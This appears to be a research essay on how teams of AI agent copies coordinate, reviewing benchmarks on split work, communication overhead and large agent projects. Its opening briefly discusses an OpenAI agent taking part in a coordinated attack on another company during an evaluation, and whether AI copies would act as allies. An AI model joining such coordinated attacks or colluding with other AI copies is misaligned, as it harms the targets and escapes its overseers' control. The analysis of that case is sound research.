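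Goedecke's main evidence is a line from the reasoning of an OpenAI agent that took part in a coordinated attack on another company during an internal evaluation in 2026: "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit". The agent then considered that the group might still find something useful to everyone. Goedecke concludes that the agent was looking for a benefit to its own task and didn't treat the other agent's task as its own. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a loyal team member with limited time would also have to ask whether helping a colleague was worth delaying its own work, and we can't tell from one line which of these the agent was doing.

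Other critics argue that an AI can't verify what another AI wants by reading its weights, since nobody knows how to identify goals that way. This objection is stronger against alliances between different AIs than against groups of copies. A copy that confirms its partner has the same weights has good evidence that both respond to the same context in the same way, even if neither can say what their goals are. They may still act differently once their contexts differ, particularly if one has received instructions from somebody else.

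Researchers could test much of this disagreement by measuring how copies behave:

| What to measure | If copies act as one agent | If copies act as many minds |
|---|---|---|
| How often a copy gives up its own task when another copy's task is worth more to the group | Almost always | Mainly when its own task benefits |
| How well a copy predicts another copy's choice without seeing its whole context | Much better than it predicts a different model | Little better |
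| How much worse the group does with separate contexts than one instance does with all the information | Slightly | Considerably |
| How much of each copy's work goes into messages as the group grows | A small, steady share | A growing share |

The first row tests for conflicts of interest, which Goedecke emphasises. The last two are more relevant to the complexity results, and they depend on the job as well as the copies. A thousand copies searching separate files for a known error barely need to communicate. But if they are defending a network against an opponent who reacts to every move, what one copy sees may change what all the others should do. Copies with perfectly aligned goals could therefore act like one agent when searching files but still struggle as a team when defending the network.

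## What happens when copies of AI models work together?

Researchers have begun to measure how well teams of AI agents (models that act through tools such as a code editor) work together. Most of these teams are a few copies of one model. They tend to do well when the work splits into separate pieces, and often do worse than a single agent when it doesn't. Companies have also announced successes with much larger teams. It is less clear whether the computational hardness of planning in a team has anything to do with the cases where teams do worse than a single agent.

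### How far a job can be split

Adding workers speeds up only the part of a job that they can do at the same time. If that part is a fraction p of the work, Amdahl's law says that s workers can finish at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one.

| Share of the work that can be split | 2 agents | 5 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 times as fast | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
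| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this on teams of one to five identical agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each job, such as writing a library of mathematical functions, had 20 programming subtasks. In the version that was easiest to split, 18 of the subtasks were independent, while in the hardest, 16 depended on each other.

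When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, larger teams were, as expected, much faster on the independent subtasks and barely faster on the dependent ones. The median speed-up across all the jobs was 1.36. When the agents had to divide the work themselves, the median was 0.88, so a typical team took about 14% longer than one agent would have.

The self-organised teams lost time when agents edited the same file at the same moment, replaced work a teammate had finished, or started on a function before the parts it needed existed. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work. The self-organised teams also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything.

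Self-organised teams did cope better with slow members, because a faster agent could pick up whatever work was left. Their slowest agent in a round typically finished 1.4 seconds after the average, compared with 2.6 seconds in the other teams. This advantage was too small to make up for the conflicts.

Teams also used more tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, which developers usually charge for. On the jobs with the most dependencies, teams with assigned work used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size but speed did not.

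The shortfall also depended on the model. On the jobs that were easiest to split, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with assigned work did not fall significantly short of Amdahl's limit, while teams of the other two models did. All three models had the same jobs, so the jobs alone can't explain the shortfall.

### Teams against a single agent with the same budget

A slow team may still be worth having if it gives better answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models up to the level of GPT-5. Each team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so it could not do better just by computing more. The table gives the change in average success rate, relative to a single agent, for the worst and best kinds of team.

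| Work | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In the financial tasks, a single agent searched the news and company filings one after the other and covered each thinly, while a team could search them all at once. The Minecraft tasks had no work to split up this way. To make a stone wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to a grid and crafts the wall. Teams with a coordinator gave the recipe to one agent and the crafting to another, and had a third check an inventory that every agent could already see.

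The Minecraft losses are poor evidence that planning for a team is intractable, because the right plan had only three steps and a single agent could carry it out. The teams wasted a fixed budget on unnecessary work. The figures for command-line tasks and software are also rough, since each model and team type attempted only 20 tasks, so one task changes a success rate by five percentage points.

Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. By one estimate, coordination failures multiplied errors by 17.2 when agents worked separately and their answers were simply combined, but by 4.4 when a coordinator checked the answers first. However, this estimate measures extra work, and the share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

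Newer models may gain more from teamwork. According to OpenAI's own figures in R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on a later version of the command-line test, and 91.9 when it could hand work to subagents. That is over a quarter fewer failures, but the gain might come from extra computing if the subagents used more of it.

It is also unclear how much control a coordinator should have. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, gave five agents based on the model Qwen3-Next-80B the same questions under 15 arrangements. At one extreme, a controller planned the work and reviewed the results. At the other, agents decided for themselves whether to answer a question, split it or pass it on. In between, a coordinator broke up the question and sent some parts to each system. Average accuracy on four of the question sets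 was:

| Questions | Controller decides | Best arrangement in between | Agents decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 22% | 89% | 95% |
| Competition mathematics | 62% | 67% | 48% |
| General exam questions | 66% | 86% | 84% |
| Graduate-level questions | 56% | 73% | 55% |

An arrangement between the two extremes did best in five of the six settings that Peng and colleagues tested. That count means little by itself, because 13 of the 15 arrangements were in between. If all 15 were equally good, one of those 13 would do best in a given setting about 87% of the time. Luck is unlikely to explain some of the gaps, such as the one for graduate-level questions. But the two extremes also received each question whole, so the others may have done better because their questions were broken up. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that mixing the two systems caused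 the gains.

### Partners who can't see each other's work

In most of these experiments, the agents could see the same question or the same files. In *CooperBench*, which is closer to a Dec-POMDP, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents separate copies of a program. Each agent had to add a different feature and could read only its own instructions. The agents could message each other at any time but could not see each other's code. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features. They had already written a joint solution for every pair of features, so they knew that the features could coexist.

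Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the 652 tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent adding both features. The paired agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which made their edits clash less often but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use.

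The researchers read 50 failed attempts closely to find out what went wrong. In 42% of them, an agent knew what its partner was doing and carried on as if it didn't. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents didn't exchange the information they needed, for example because one ignored a direct question. Agents did better when they started by making a plan. Their edits clashed in 29% of those attempts, compared with 52% of the rest.

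Pairs that did worse than a single agent could have come close to the solo success rate without solving a hard planning problem. One agent could have sent the other its instructions in a single message and then done nothing, leaving its partner to add both features. The rules let agents divide the work however they liked, and raising the limit of 100 actions per agent did not improve results.

Some of the difficulty came from keeping the agents' code apart. A May 2026 run from the CooperBench (2026) project, apparently with GPT-5.5, let agents share their changes through git, the standard tool for combining programmers' work. Some pairs then copied each other so thoroughly that both agents submitted the same code, which contained only one of the features. In another version, a lead agent combined the changes and resolved most of the clashes, but 87% of those teams' failures came from a broken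 or incomplete combination. Writing each feature was not the main problem in either version.

Talking can even do harm. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) put a simulated robot dog and a simulated humanoid in a house where each saw different rooms. They had to do chores together, and only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch on objects. The table gives the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

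| Messages | Chores completed | Decisions in which both chose the same action | Messages per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Each takes the place of an action | 53% | 2% | 3.8 |
| Free | 41% | 22% | 13.4 |

Without messages, the agents completed the most chores, even though they almost always duplicated each other's actions. When they could talk, at least 60% of the objects they mentioned were ones neither had seen. They planned around those objects or agreed that a chore was finished when it wasn't.

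A team can always ignore a free channel, so the fall from 71% to 41% must come from how the models used it. The exact size of the fall is uncertain, because the stated sample is 80 attempts, but most of the published success rates are impossible with 80 and all of them are possible with 51. The models also date from 2024. Two others from that period, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, did worse with messages too, although Mistral Large's success rate fell by only 5 percentage points.

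Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *GenCoord* how much can depend on the form of a message. In one of their Minecraft tasks, the first agent knows that somebody has ordered a crafting table, and the second knows which agent is supposed to make it. The first agent therefore doesn't know whether to hand over planks or a finished table. Instead of chatting, it sends a short code listing the steps it will take and the steps it wants its partner to take. A program checks that the two lists fit together. If the plan conflicts with what the partner knows, the partner can propose a different division of the steps.

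With small models trained for the purpose, this method was as successful as free-form messages and cut the median time to settle who would do what by 68%. Putting the same information in a wordier standard format took almost as long as free-form messages, so the agents saved time mainly by writing less. However, the designers had already fixed the list of skills and the few ways of dividing each task. Allies or copies facing a new problem would first have to work out what they needed to tell each other.

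### Much larger projects

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. According to Anthropic, they produced about 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel. However, the programs it produced were slower than those the established compiler GCC produces with its optimisations turned off.

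No agent was in charge. Each worked on its own copy of the code, claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, and merged its changes when it finished. If two agents claimed the same task, git made the later one choose another. A large test suite showed what still didn't work, and at first there were plenty of separate faults to fix.

This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was in effect a single large test. All 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and gave the new compiler only a random selection. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could work on different faults. The extra agents became useful again because a person had found a way to split the job and a finished compiler already existed to check against.

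Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 28 August OpenAI put around 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI says the agents proved within 88 hours that the equations sometimes break down under extreme conditions. If all the agents ran throughout, their combined running time was about a century.

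We can't tell from the number of agents how much they cooperated. Suppose 10,000 agents worked alone and each had a one in 5,000 chance of finding a proof. At least one would succeed about 86% of the time. The problem also had parts that people could work on separately, since two mathematicians had already released work on crucial sub-questions. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, accused OpenAI of muscling in on their work, which the company denied.

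The compiler and the proof both suited large teams because people or programs could check the results. A wrong attempt wasted computing power but did no lasting damage, so a team could make thousands of them. Companies also choose which projects to announce, and they probably would not have announced that a team of 10,000 agents had made no progress. These successes show that large groups of copies can do some very demanding work, but they are much weaker evidence about jobs where one copy's mistake ruins the others' work, or where nobody can tell a good result from a bad one until it is too late.

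### Is the overhead evidence of hardness?

A team can do worse than one planner who sees everything because its members lack information, because finding a good joint plan takes too much computing, or because they plan and communicate badly. The NEXP result is about the computing needed to find the best joint plan. Most of the evidence so far points to bad planning and communication. Pairs of coding agents missed a fix that needed only one message, household robots did worse when given a free communication channel, and a shorter message format removed most of a delay. None of this would have happened if the agents had been planning as well as their computing power allowed.

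The best candidate for evidence of hardness is a small experiment in which Khatua and colleagues increased the number of coding agents. On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each agent adds another feature that has to work. The table compares these results with two simple models that both start from the two-agent result.

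| Agents | If each agent fails independently | Measured | If each pair of agents clashes independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 57% | 47% | 32% |
| 4 | 47% | 30% | 10% |

The measured decline is steeper than independent mistakes would explain, so the agents were probably interfering with each other. But it is gentler than it would be if every pair were equally likely to clash, and the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of agents. The decline can therefore be explained without an exponential effect, though such an effect would be hard to detect with at most four agents.

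Better models may not get rid of the overhead. Today's agents may be making avoidable mistakes on small problems and still face a computational barrier on larger ones. Testing whether they do would take a different kind of experiment.

Researchers could start with problems small enough for a computer to find the best joint plan, such as the two-person tiger problem. With three steps, the best plan earns 13.0 points on average if the copies share everything at once, and 5.2 if they share nothing. Suppose two copies that share nothing earn 3.0 points with a plan they wrote themselves, and 5.0 when they receive the best plan in advance. The 10 points they lose would then break down as follows:

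| Comparison | Points lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan with sharing, and best plan without | 7.8 | Missing information |
| Best plan without sharing, and what the copies earn when they are given it | 0.2 | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| What they earn with the best plan, and with their own | 2.0 | A worse plan |

The next experiment would enlarge the problem by adding steps, members or private signals, and measure how much computing the copies need to keep the loss from a worse plan below a set level. If the loss comes from a lack of skill, newer models or training in teamwork should reduce it, and the computing required should grow slowly with the size of the problem. If it comes from the computational hardness of the problem, the computing required should grow exponentially for every model and for the best specialised planning programs.

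Computers can't find the best joint plan for the larger problems, so researchers would have to build each of those problems around a good plan they already knew, much as Khatua and colleagues wrote joint solutions before testing any agents. But problems built this way may be easier than natural ones, so this method could miss some of the difficulty.

Researchers should give the same problems to teams of copies, teams of different models and teams of people, with the same information and the same limits on messages. They should also give them to a single agent with the whole team's computing budget. If copies gain from being alike, they should beat a mixed team of equally able models, especially when they can exchange few messages. It isn't yet clear that people would do better than the AI teams. Khatua and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams, which they say usually become more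 productive as members are added, but they did not give people the same tasks.

In the experiments described here, the agents worked on a shared task with no opponent. Some of the teams should also face an opponent that can watch them and adapt to what they do.
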